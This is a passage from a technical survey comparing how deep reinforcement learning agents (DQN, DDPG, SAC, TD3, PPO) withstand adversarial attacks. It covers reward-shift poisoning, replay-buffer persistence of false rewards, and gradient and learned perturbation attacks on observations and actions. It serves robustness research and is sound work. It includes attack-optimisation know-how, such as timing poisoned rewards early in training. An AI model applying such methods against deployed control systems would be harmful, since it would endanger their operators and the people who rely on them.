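The result is different when an action can end the episode early. If $N$ steps remain, the shift changes the total discounted reward by $c(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, so longer episodes gain or lose more. In cart-pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. Subtracting 1.1 makes each step a loss of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, balancing the pole for 200 steps then gives a total of −8.7, while dropping it after ten gives −1.0, so the agent does best by letting the pole fall. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used this shift as a simple attack on a DQN agent.

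The size of the shift also matters. Adding 0.5 to MountainCar's reward of −1 per step makes it −0.5, so the agent should still reach the flag as soon as possible. Adding 1.1 makes it +0.1, so the best policy is never to reach the flag. DDPG is vulnerable in the same way when its actions affect the length of the episode. In the usual versions of the simulated robot tasks, Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah's runs for a fixed time, so a uniform shift could change the best policy in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah.

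Clipping can make even a tiny uniform shift in rewards harmful. The 2013 version of DQN clips every positive reward to 1, so if an attacker adds 0.001 to each reward before clipping, every zero also becomes 1, and the agent can no longer distinguish scoring a point from doing nothing.

### How long a false reward stays in the training data

In basic Q-learning, the agent uses a false reward once, and later visits to the same state and action reduce its effect. With a step size of 0.1, less than 10% of the direct effect remains after 22 further visits with correct targets. With a replay buffer, the agent can keep learning from the false reward until the record leaves the buffer.

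A record in a full buffer of $N$ transitions stays there for $N$ steps. If the algorithm makes $u$ updates per step and draws $B$ records for each update, the expected number of draws is

$$N \times u \times \frac{B}{N} = uB.$$

The size of the buffer cancels out, so it affects how long a record remains in use but not how many times the agent draws it. For the 2013 version of DQN, the result is the 32 draws calculated earlier. The 2015 version made one update for every four actions, which reduces the number to 8. Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG with one update per step. When the input was a list of joint positions and speeds, they used a batch of 64, so the agent drew each record about 64 times. For image inputs, they used a batch of 16.

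Records stored early in training are drawn more often because the buffer holds fewer records then. With a buffer of a million transitions, a record stored at step 100,000 is drawn, on average, about 2.4 times the usual number of times, which is 19 draws for the 2015 DQN settings and 154 for DDPG with a batch of 64. An attacker who can access only a small part of training would therefore get more use out of each false reward by inserting it near the start, as long as training continues until the record leaves the buffer.

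If an attacker falsifies 10,000 consecutive rewards, the false records make up 1% of a full buffer for both DQN and DDPG. DDPG draws each record, true or false, eight times as often as DQN, so the false share of the training data is the same for both agents. The higher reuse therefore doesn't show that DDPG is eight times as vulnerable, but it does give the critic more chances to fit a false reward closely before new experience arrives. After the attack ends, both agents continue to draw the false records for up to a million more steps.

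On-policy methods discard their data much sooner. A3C normally uses each transition for one update, while PPO makes several passes over a batch before collecting a new one. A false reward can still have a lasting effect if it changes the policy enough to alter which states the agent visits next.

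## Experiments that attack both kinds of trained agent

The mathematical bounds don't settle which kind of agent loses more in practice, and experiments on trained agents give mixed results. Huang and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than two methods with randomised policies, and Russo and Proutiere found it more vulnerable than DDPG. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found that DQN lost less than SAC, a relative of DDPG, under the strongest attack on one task, and that neither agent lost much on another. These findings may not conflict, because the experiments used different tasks, budgets and attacks as well as different agents.

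### DQN against randomised policies

Huang's team trained DQN, TRPO and A3C agents on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the agents used the same network architecture, received the same images and chose from the same list of actions. The team trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm, set aside those that scored well below the best, and attacked at most three of the rest. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one agent remained. Each result is an average over ten runs of an agent.

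In many cases, a single FGSM step with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary images have 256 levels of brightness, so this change is about a quarter of one level, and rounding the altered image to whole levels would restore the original. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers that enter the network rather than a stored image.

At the same ε, the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

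DQN was more susceptible than TRPO or A3C, especially to the $\ell_\infty$ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is probably not because the attack on DQN was stronger. TRPO and A3C networks output action probabilities directly, but Huang and colleagues had to compute DQN's gradient through a softmax that the agent itself doesn't use, which if anything weakens the attack.

TRPO's random choice of actions is a more plausible explanation. If an alteration lowers the probability of the best action from 0.9 to 0.45, a TRPO agent still takes that action almost half the time, whereas a DQN agent stops taking an action as soon as another has a higher estimated value. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it involved few agents. If the explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about DDPG, whose actor, like a DQN agent, doesn't choose at random.

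In the black-box tests by Huang's team, alterations made using another agent's network still lowered the target's scores substantially in most games when the two agents had learned by different algorithms. Alterations made using the target's own network lowered scores more, though for the $\ell_1$ attack the difference was usually small. An alteration that misleads both a TRPO agent and a DQN agent can't depend entirely on how either one chooses its actions, so some of the weakness must come from what the agents share, such as the architecture and the images.

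### DQN and DDPG on related control tasks

Russo and Proutiere attacked DQN agents in discrete MountainCar and cart-pole, and DDPG agents in continuous MountainCar and LunarLander, where a spacecraft must fire its engines to land gently. They trained three agents for each task, all to within 5% of a reference score. They used DDPG to train an attacker against one of the three agents at ε = 0.05, and ran this attacker against all three. For comparison, they also ran an attack that takes one gradient step of the full permitted length, using the objective that Pattanaik's team proposed.

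At ε = 0.07, the learned attack reduced the agents' performance by 30% in discrete MountainCar and by 13% in the continuous version. At ε = 0.05, the average loss in discrete MountainCar was 28.5%, which appears to be the average over all three agents.

| Task | Agent | Gradient attack | Learned attack, all three agents | Learned attack, the agent it trained against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete MountainCar | DQN | 14.5% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
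| Cart-pole | DQN | 5.3% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Continuous MountainCar | DDPG | 1.5% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | DDPG | 1.3% gain | 11.8% | 17.9% |

Outside discrete MountainCar, the two families had similar losses. The DQN agents lost about 17% in cart-pole, and the DDPG agents lost between 12% and 18% in LunarLander.

The high average loss for discrete MountainCar, 28.5%, comes largely from the agent that the attacker trained against, which lost 49.9%. If the three agents count equally, the other two lost an average of 17.8%. The same calculation for continuous MountainCar gives 11.3%. The two versions therefore differ by 39.5 percentage points for the agents that the attackers trained against, but by only 6.5 points for the others. One unusually weak DQN agent, or an attacker that had learned that agent's particular faults, could account for most of the difference.

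Russo and Proutiere note that they did not normalise some components of the LunarLander state, which may be why the agents suffered major losses only at ε = 0.1 or more. The agents also differed in ways unrelated to how they choose actions. In MountainCar, the DQN network had three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units, while the DDPG actor had two of 400 and 300. DQN trained for 40,000 steps and DDPG for 20,000. The attacker trained for 60,000 steps against DDPG and 40,000 against DQN, so a shorter training run doesn't explain why it did less damage to DDPG.

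Their most damaging attack was on DQN agents playing Pong. The attacker could move the ball or one of the bats by a single pixel, which they equate with ε = 0.013. After about 500 games of training, the attacker had cut the agent's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. They didn't test a DDPG agent on a comparable task, so this result shows how badly DQN can fail but not whether DDPG would have done better.

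### The same delay as two different percentages

The two versions of MountainCar have different rewards, so equal delays don't produce equal percentage losses. In a separate test on the discrete version, Russo and Proutiere found that the car took 103 steps on average without an attack. Suppose that an attack lengthens this to 140 steps in both versions. In the discrete version, each step costs 1. In the standard continuous version, the car earns 100 at the flag and pays 0.1 for each step at full force. If it pushes at full force throughout, the losses are:

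| How the rewards add up | Loss in the discrete version | Loss in the continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 36% | 4% |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ per decision, with one decision every four steps | 30% | 14% |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ per step | 17% | 42% |

The same delay can look nine times as harmful in the discrete version as in the continuous one, or less than half as harmful, depending on the method. Russo and Proutiere refer to cumulative reward in the main text and discounted reward in the appendix. The middle row matches their settings, a discount factor of 0.99 and each action repeated for four steps. Its losses of 30% and 14% nearly match the published 30% and 13%.

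The published percentages are what one would expect if the attack had slowed both cars by the same amount, so they are weak evidence that DDPG coped better. The calculation doesn't prove that the delays were equal, because a DDPG agent may need fewer steps than a DQN agent even without an attack, and it may not push at full force.

### Pong against a walking robot

Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick attacked DQN on Pong, and both DDPG and PPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in *MI-RFGSM*. The DDPG results come from a manuscript on a co-author's website. Ali's master's thesis, *ACADIA* (2022), covers only DQN and PPO. It builds on a conference paper about closely related attacks.

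On Pong, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, every attack designed to push the DQN agent away from its preferred action, even a single FGSM step, lowered its score to −21, the minimum possible. Because the attacks all reached the minimum, these scores can't be used to rank them or to tell how much budget each one needed.

The same FGSM attack left the DDPG agent with an average reward of 455 on Ant. Ali and colleagues don't report this agent's score without an attack, but they used pre-trained agents from earlier work, including Zhang and colleagues'. The standard Ant agent that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 1487 without an attack. If it was the same agent, FGSM cut its reward by about 69%.

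These results are not enough to rank the two algorithms, because the agents had different inputs and different attack budgets. The DQN agent reads pixels, while the DDPG agent reads a list of physical quantities. The budget was 0.2 for DDPG, more than six times the 8/255 (about 0.031) for DQN. The DDPG and PPO agents on Ant also had different budgets, since PPO's was 8/255.

Counting successful attacks instead of lost reward still doesn't allow a clear comparison of DQN and DDPG. On Pong, FGSM succeeded against DQN in 85% of attempts. Almost any change to the input shifts a continuous action slightly, so Ali and colleagues count an attack on DDPG as successful only if the action moves by more than a threshold. FGSM moved DDPG's action by more than 0.1 in 60% of cases and by more than 1 in fewer than 2%. DDPG can therefore look a little more robust than DQN or almost immune, depending on the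 threshold.

### Why a single step can miss an actor

Ali and colleagues ran several gradient attacks on the same DDPG agent with the same budget. Some started from the true observation, and others first took a small step in a random direction. MI-FGSM carries over part of its direction from one step to the next, and MI-RFGSM does the same after a random first step.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Random start | Average change in the action | Average reward |
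|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | No | 0.22 | 455 |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | No | 0.23 | 458 |
| PGD | 20 | Yes | 1.15 | −799 |
| I-RFGSM | 20 | Yes | 1.19 | −45 |
| MI-RFGSM | 20 | Yes | 1.16 | −199 |

When an attack started from the true observation, taking 20 steps instead of one made almost no difference. A 20-step attack with a random start moved the action about five times as far. The last three attacks all left rewards far below those under the first two, but rewards varied too much between episodes to rank the three (PGD's standard deviation was 817).

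One would expect this if the attacker tries to maximise the distance between the agent's normal action and its action under attack, because the gradient of that distance is zero at the true observation, as with MAD.

Tests with a target action support this explanation. At each step, the attacker picked a random action and tried to make the agent take it. The agent's normal action usually differs from the target, so the gradient isn't zero at the start. MI-FGSM came within 0.091 of the target on average and MI-RFGSM within 0.087, so MI-RFGSM's random start hardly mattered. Even a single FGSM step towards a random target reduced the reward to −80, compared with 455 for a step without a target.

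FGSM can thus test DQN well while barely testing DDPG. DQN's softmax loss normally has a gradient at the true observation, because the first step can already narrow the gap between the preferred action and another. An experimenter who attacks both agents with one FGSM step will tend to conclude that DDPG is more robust. Russo and Proutiere's gradient attack, which lowered DDPG's score by only 1.5% in MountainCar and slightly raised it in LunarLander, also took a single step. Their learned attack doesn't have this weakness, and it lowered the same agents' scores by 11% to 12%.

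Moving the action further does not always do more harm. Ali and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that searches, without a fixed budget, for a small alteration that works. With 1,000 steps, it moved DDPG's action by 1.47 on average and lowered the reward to −112. With 20 steps, it moved the action by 0.93 but lowered the reward to −1,430, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Ant's reward can fall far below zero, so an agent that moves energetically in the wrong way can score lower than one that barely moves.

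### Landing and driving

Mohan and colleagues built a common library for such tests and used it to attack DQN, PPO and SAC in two environments. The first was LunarLander, where DQN and PPO used discrete engine commands and SAC used continuous ones. The second was a simulated highway, where the agent receives 25 numbers describing the motion of vehicles and drives through traffic. The library also offers both discrete and continuous controls for the highway.

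They tested one trained agent per algorithm and environment, at budgets (ε) of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. For each budget they ran 40 episodes with each of three random seeds. They then plotted the average score against ε, measured the area under the curve and divided it by the area for the agent without an attack, so a result of 1 means the attack made no difference.

PGD took ten steps. The third attack, JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), changed only the two most influential inputs at each step. Without a defence, the results were:

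| Environment | Agent | Best training score | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway | DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway | PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

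In LunarLander, DQN and SAC scored nearly the same in training, which makes them easier to compare than most pairs. Testing only with FGSM would have made SAC look much more robust than DQN. But SAC looks less robust when the worst result for each agent is used, with an average loss of 41% compared with 21% for DQN. These are averages over all budgets, so the losses at ε = 0.05 were probably larger. If losses grew in proportion to ε, they would reach 82% for SAC and 41% for DQN.

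According to Mohan and colleagues, SAC is vulnerable to PGD because its smooth policy gives an iterated attack useful gradients to follow. Russo and Proutiere argue the opposite, expecting smooth policies to resist attacks. Both effects can exist, because smoothness limits how far the action shifts but also makes it easier for the attacker to find the alteration that shifts it most.

The vanishing gradient at the true observation could explain why FGSM had so little effect on SAC. Surprisingly, PGD did less damage to DQN than FGSM did, possibly because of the library's step size. Each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the budget, so an input reaches the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, whereas FGSM moves it there in one step. A larger PGD step might have done more damage to DQN.

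The budgets also differed, because the library uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm for agents with discrete actions and the $\ell_2$ norm for agents with continuous actions. With LunarLander's eight inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.141, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 limits that length to 0.05. The attacker could therefore make changes up to 2.8 times as large against DQN as against SAC. SAC still lost more under PGD, and the gap would probably have been wider with equal budgets.

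This evidence comes from one SAC agent and one DQN agent. Like DDPG, SAC uses a replay buffer and trains its actor with a critic, but SAC's objective rewards randomness, which may change how sharply the actor's output responds to its input. The result makes it doubtful that continuous actions generally protect an agent, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable DDPG is.

Mohan and colleagues explain that the PPO agent performed poorly in LunarLander, where small random-looking changes to its input sometimes improved its landings. Dividing by its low score turned modest gains into large ratios, so PPO's results above 1 do not show that attacks help a good agent.

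### Why the highway agents looked safe

On the highway, the attacks barely affected any of the agents. For PPO, the ratio was exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with no defence and with each of the six defences in the published results. Some of those defences severely damaged other agents by distorting their observations. The PPO agent most likely took the same action, or nearly the same, whatever it observed, which would explain why altering its observations had no effect.

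PPO's best training score, 28.1, was also higher than DQN's 19.1. If PPO can ignore the traffic and still outscore DQN, which may be responding to it, the task gives little reward for using the observation, and an attacker who alters the observation can't lower the score much. DQN's ratio of at least 0.969 could therefore reflect an undemanding task rather than a robust agent.

SAC is different because its score depended heavily on accurate observations. When Mohan and colleagues replaced each observation with the average of the last three, a standard defence, the ratio under attack fell from 1.00 to between 0.53 and 0.55. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to about 0.16. The attacks on SAC may have failed because their budget was too small. They had an $\ell_2$ budget, and with 25 inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ budget with the same ε permits changes up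 to five times as long.

SAC's best score of 163.5 was more than eight times DQN's, which suggests that the two versions of the task used different rewards or episode lengths. The highway experiment is closer to a real application than Ant or MountainCar, but it can't show whether a driving system would be safer choosing from a list of manoeuvres or steering continuously.

### Differences within each family

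The choice of network can matter as much as the choice between DQN and DDPG. Russo and Proutiere also attacked DRQN, a version of DQN with memory. At ε = 0.05 in discrete MountainCar, the learned attack reduced DRQN's performance by 16.8%, compared with 28.5% for DQN. Both agents take the highest-valued action from the same list, so continuous actions can't explain the 11.7-point difference. In cart-pole, memory reduced the loss by only two or three points. Russo and Proutiere trained only one DRQN agent per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

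Pattanaik and colleagues found a similar difference between two other value-based agents, Double DQN and one that computed its Q-values from radial basis functions. These functions are smooth bumps that each respond to one region of the state space. The agent with radial basis functions was more resilient, although both agents chose actions in the same way. Flatter value estimates may explain this, since they raise a value-based agent's threshold.

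*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tests universal perturbations, alterations that an attacker computes in advance and reuses for many observations. It attacks DQN agents on Pong and Freeway and PPO agents on two simulated walking robots. The paper concludes that the attacks behave similarly with discrete and continuous actions. It also notes that lowering the value PPO's critic gives to a state doesn't necessarily make the agent choose a worse action.

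There is less evidence on action attacks. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) compares Double DQN with PPO in LunarLander and in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to walk. One attacker chose the worst change to the action at each step, and another planned how to spread a budget of changes over several steps. The planning attacker generally did more damage. PPO held up better than Double DQN, and the paper conjectures that this is because Double DQN has a single best action in each state, whereas PPO trained with some randomness.

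The second half of this conjecture is more convincing than the first. An action attack changes the action after the agent has chosen it, so it makes little difference whether that action was the only one the agent rated as good. The agent then has to recover from the resulting state, and training with random actions helps it learn to do so. DDPG, which the experiment did not include, might gain the same benefit because it trains with noise around the actor's output and so sees the results of many slightly wrong actions.

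### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Each published comparison leaves several differences between the agents besides their way of choosing actions.

| Comparison | Task and actions | Scores without attack | Budget | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: DQN, TRPO, A3C | Same games, same list of actions | Selected for good performance, not matched | Same | One FGSM step |
| Russo and Proutiere: DQN, DDPG | Two versions of MountainCar, otherwise different tasks | Each close to its own reference | Same ε, but not all states normalised | Gradient step and learned attack |
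| Mohan and colleagues: DQN, SAC | Same environments, different actions | Close in LunarLander, far apart on the highway | Same ε, different norms | FGSM, PGD, JSMA |
| Ali and colleagues: DQN, DDPG | Pong and Ant | Not given for DDPG | 0.031 and 0.2 | Mostly the same gradient attacks |

A fair test would train both agents on the same continuous task with the same reward function. The DQN agent would choose from a list of control settings within DDPG's range, and the experimenter would vary the list's length. LunarLander has two continuous controls, so three, five or nine settings per control would give DQN 9, 25 or 81 actions. If the difference in the agents' vulnerability to attack shrank as the list grew, the coarseness of DQN's actions would be a likely cause. Rounding a DDPG agent's output to the same settings would provide another check, because both agents would then have the same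 available actions but choose among them differently.

The agents should have similar scores before the attack, so an experimenter can save each agent at several points in training and pair saved versions that perform equally well. The scores can then be rescaled so that random play is 0 and the unattacked agent is 1. Dividing by the original score alone can mislead, because the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. For example, an agent whose LunarLander score falls from 280 to 140 has lost half its score, but if random play scores about −200, the agent keeps 71% of its advantage over random play. Rescaling would also reveal tasks in which an agent can score well without using its observations.

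Both agents should receive the same normalised observations, and the attacks on them should use the same norm and range of budgets. The experiment should test several values of ε because a perturbation must pass a threshold to change a value-based agent's action, while an actor has no such threshold, so either agent could look more robust at a single budget.

The same attack can be weaker against one agent than the other, as the FGSM results for DDPG show. It is better to give the attacker the same computing time and access for both agents, run several attacks on each, and report each agent's worst result. These attacks should include PGD with random starts and a learned black-box attack. The experimenter should also train a new attacker for each agent. In discrete MountainCar, Russo and Proutiere's attacker did far more damage to the agent it was trained against than to the other two.

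Finally, the test needs many more trained agents. The losses of the three DQN agents in that experiment had a standard deviation of at least 18 percentage points, though part of this spread comes from training the attacker on only one of them. If both kinds of agent varied that much, an experimenter would need about 50 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the 5% significance level.

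## Experiments that compare DDPG with other continuous-control agents

DQN and DDPG differ both in the actions available to them and in how they choose among those actions. Comparing DDPG with other continuous-action agents removes the first difference. If an actor and a critic were enough to protect an agent, DDPG should withstand attacks about as well as other actor-critic agents do on the same tasks.

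In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) compared PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. They trained the agents on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. Each result is an average over six random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed. All five algorithms train an actor and a critic, but the critics of PPO and TRPO estimate only the value of a state.

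### Simple disturbances

Most of the attacks add a number to each component of the observation or the action. Its size is random, a percentage of the full range, or a percentage of the component's current value. Its sign is the same as the component's, the opposite, or random. These disturbances resemble a faulty sensor, extra friction or an unexpected load. Liu and colleagues call them black-box attacks, but their attacker, unlike Russo and Proutiere's, does not learn from the agent's responses.

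DDPG was the most sensitive to these disturbances overall. TD3 and SAC were the least sensitive, and the gap was large. A trained TD3 agent works the same way as a trained DDPG agent, with one actor network that outputs one action, so any difference in robustness between them must come from what their actors learned.

DDPG's ranking as the most vulnerable agent depended heavily on Ant, the four-legged robot task. When Liu and colleagues left Ant out, TRPO ranked as the most vulnerable. Ant was also the exception to their finding that changes added to an action do the most damage when they have the opposite sign to the action. On Ant, opposite-sign changes raised the reward of most agents, while same-sign changes were among the most harmful. Opposite-sign changes weaken every motor command, which should not help a well-trained robot, and they suspect that the agents had not converged to the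 best policies.

Reporting losses as percentages may also have exaggerated DDPG's losses on Ant. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, which proposed TD3, reports Ant scores of 889 for a retuned DDPG agent and 4,372 for TD3. A loss of 1,000 points would be 112% of that DDPG agent's score and 23% of the TD3 agent's. Liu and colleagues trained their agents to roughly match published scores, so there was probably a similar gap between their DDPG and TD3 agents. DDPG could then look several times as fragile as TD3 after losing the same number of points.

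### Gradient attacks change the ranking

Liu and colleagues also ran three white-box attacks: FGSM and PGD on observations, and the myopic action-space attack (MAS) on actions. MAS uses a gradient to find the change to the current action that most reduces the expected reward, and ignores any changes the attacker will make later.

Most agents lost similar amounts of reward under FGSM and PGD, but DDPG and TD3 lost the most. Leaving out the Ant environment narrowed the differences. Under MAS, SAC's reward dropped sharply even at a small budget, with or without Ant, while the other agents performed much alike. TD3 and SAC were the two most robust agents under simple disturbances, but each had a serious weakness once the attacker could compute gradients.

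An agent with a steep actor, whose actions can change sharply when its inputs change slightly, may still perform well under random noise because the noise, like random search, seldom points in the most harmful direction. Ant has 111 inputs, and noise that moves each one up or down at random by the full budget would typically change an equally weighted sum of them only 9% as much as FGSM does.

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, optimized attacks lowered a standard SAC agent's HalfCheetah score more than random noise did. The agent scored 10,985 without an attack and 6,411 when uniform noise altered its observations. It scored 3,288 under MAD, which alters observations to change the agent's action as much as possible, and −51 against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Mohan and colleagues also found SAC particularly vulnerable to PGD in LunarLander.

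In the white-box comparison, Liu and colleagues used each actor's own training loss as the attack objective, so the objective differed between algorithms. For DDPG and TD3, raising the loss lowers $Q(\bar{s},\mu(\bar{s}))$, the objective that Pattanaik and colleagues used and Zhang and colleagues later corrected. The losses of PPO and TRPO contain no Q-value. The performance of DDPG and TD3 may have dropped more partly because the attacker got better information from their losses, and a better objective might have reduced it even further.

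### What the scores average away

Liu and colleagues summarise each agent with a robustness score and a sensitivity score. Let $\Delta R_b$ be the percentage change in reward at a budget of $b$%, so that a loss is negative. For simple disturbances, robustness is the average of $\Delta R_b$ over the budgets 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50, over all attacks and tasks. Sensitivity is the average of the absolute changes between neighbouring budgets:

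$$|\Delta R_{10}-\Delta R_{5}| + |\Delta R_{15}-\Delta R_{10}| + \cdots + |\Delta R_{50}-\Delta R_{25}|.$$

If the reward falls steadily as the budget grows, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is the difference between the losses at 5% and 50%. An agent that loses 80% of its reward at the smallest budget and no more after that has a sensitivity of zero, because the score excludes the drop between 0 and 5%. This matters for HalfCheetah, where observation attacks caused their largest drop at budgets between 0 and 10%.

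For white-box attacks, robustness is the average change in reward under MAS, FGSM and PGD, and sensitivity is based on the differences between those three results. The three differences always add up to twice the gap between the highest and lowest result. White-box sensitivity therefore measures how much the results vary between attacks, not how fast an agent deteriorates as the attack budget grows. An agent that loses all its reward under all three attacks would again have a sensitivity of zero.

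Averaging also explains how TD3 could rank as the most robust agent overall under white-box attacks while being one of the two most sensitive to FGSM and PGD. At small budgets, MAS increased TD3's reward by almost 100% on average, but this effect disappeared when Ant was excluded. If the other four tasks were unaffected, TD3's reward on Ant must have increased by about 500%. Such gains offset losses under other attacks. An agent that loses 60% under FGSM and PGD but gains 60% under MAS has an average loss of 20%, so it looks more robust than one that loses 40% under every attack. But an attacker who can choose the method would use FGSM or PGD against the first agent and cause the 60% loss.

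The average is more useful for estimating how an agent copes with varied accidental faults. For security, the lowest reward under any attack is more relevant, and by that measure SAC's good results in noise don't offset its drop under MAS.

### How TD3's training might protect it

Liu and colleagues suggest three reasons TD3 and SAC coped better than DDPG with simple disturbances. Both use two critics, which reduces overestimation of Q-values. TD3 also adds noise to the target action, and SAC's objective rewards randomness. The researchers describe the last two as indirect forms of adversarial training, but did not test any of the three.

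The way DDPG learns gives this explanation some support. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* warns that a deterministic actor can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic overrates a force of 0.6 by 1 point, and the error falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An actor that always outputs 0.6 gains the full point in estimated value. An actor whose output varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gains only 0.24 on average, because most of its actions miss the peak. A deterministic actor can therefore raise its estimated value more by moving to a narrow error, and DDPG's target then passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

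TD3 reduces this effect by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at ±0.5, to the target actor's action. In the example, the false peak adds about 0.24 to the target instead of 1. A real peak that spans a wide range of actions loses much less. The target is therefore higher for actions that remain good after a small change, so there is reason to expect some resistance to disturbed actions.

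The second critic helps in a related way. If two critics make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 on average. This underestimate grows with the size of the errors, so training steers TD3 toward states whose values it can estimate reliably. An agent that stays in familiar states may recover more easily when a disturbance pushes it off course.

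In the earlier bound on the loss from an altered observation, a more accurate critic can reduce $G$, the slope of the true Q-value at the actor's action, and training that favours broad peaks can reduce the curvature $M$. Neither change directly reduces $L_\mu$, which measures how steeply the actor responds to its input, because TD3 adds its noise to the action, not the observation. This fits TD3's results, since FGSM and PGD search for the direction in which the actor's response does the most harm.

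SAC's results fit the proposed explanation less well. If its random actions in training worked like adversarial training, they should protect it best against changes to its actions, yet it failed under MAS, which makes such changes. Liu and colleagues do not explain this result. Varied actions may also help SAC's critic estimate more accurately which nearby actions are bad, which would make the critic more useful to an attacker.

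The study can't separate robustness from better performance either. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* measured what happens to the score without an attack when TD3 loses one component:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the twin-critic target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
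| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

On Ant, removing the target noise made almost no difference, while removing the twin-critic target cut the score by 80%. The second critic could therefore make TD3 look more robust on Ant just by raising the score from which Liu and colleagues calculate the percentage loss. Attacking each of these versions and rescaling the scores to account for the difference in performance would show whether any component protects the agent.

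### Small changes to observations, large changes to actions

Liu and colleagues found that simple disturbances to observations generally did more damage than disturbances to actions at budgets up to 50%. Above 50%, action disturbances did more. The damage from altered observations levelled off, while the damage from altered actions kept growing up to the largest budget, 200%. Much of this growth came from Ant, but a weaker version of the pattern remained without it.

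The actor's steepness can explain the difference when perturbations are small. If the normal action is at a peak of the Q-value, changing it directly by a small $\delta$ lowers the Q-value by only about $\tfrac{1}{2}M\delta^2$. A change to the observation passes through the actor first, which can amplify it. With $L_\mu = 4$, an observation change of 0.05 can move the action by 0.2, and the loss can be 16 times as large as from changing the action by 0.05. The quadratic loss also matches the results on HalfCheetah, where changing actions by up to 5% had little effect but each further increase did more damage.

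When the budget is already large, increasing it strengthens an observation attack less than an action attack. If the disturbance is a percentage of the current value and has the opposite sign, a budget of 100% turns every observation into zero. The agent then has no information about its state, and a larger disturbance can only mislead it. The same disturbance to an action switches the motors off at 100% and runs them in reverse at 200%. An attacker who controls the motors directly can also produce actions that the actor would never choose.

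These thresholds don't apply to every attack. Joint angles and motor forces have no common unit, so there is no natural way to make a budget for changing one equal to a budget for changing the other. In the white-box tests, observation and action attacks did similar damage at larger budgets, but those budgets used a different scale, so they don't show where the threshold for simple disturbances lies.

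### Planning several steps ahead

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the 2019 paper in which PPO held up better than Double DQN, introduced both MAS and a look-ahead attack (LAS). LAS simulates the next few steps and uses more of its budget on those where the predicted harm is greater. For example, MAS might change the action by up to 0.6 at each of five steps, while LAS can distribute the same total of 3 unevenly. With that total, only LAS succeeded against PPO in LunarLander. In one episode, the spacecraft landed, took off again and hovered until time ran out, wasting fuel. LAS's advantage shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks were very damaging.

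The Double DQN agent in that experiment handled continuous actions with normalized advantage functions, a method in which the Q-value is a quadratic function of the action and the network outputs the location of its peak. The agent can therefore find its highest-valued action without checking a list of actions or training a separate actor. The comparison with PPO is especially relevant because the value-based agent lost more even though both agents had continuous actions.

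The attack on Double DQN lowered the Q-value, which estimates future reward, while the attack on PPO lowered the probability of the action, on the assumption that improbable actions are bad. PPO may have faced a weaker attack, because an action can be improbable without being very harmful.

In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker that learns a model of the task's dynamics instead of using the simulator. The attacker chooses its perturbations based on the model's predictions. On four MuJoCo tasks (Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid), this attack did more damage than attacks without a model and was better at driving agents into unsafe states.

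A more recent method estimates the long-term effect of an action attack without simulating future steps. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a critic on the assumption that the attacker will make the worst permitted change at every later step. For a deterministic actor, its values satisfy

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\mu(s')+\delta\big)\right].$$

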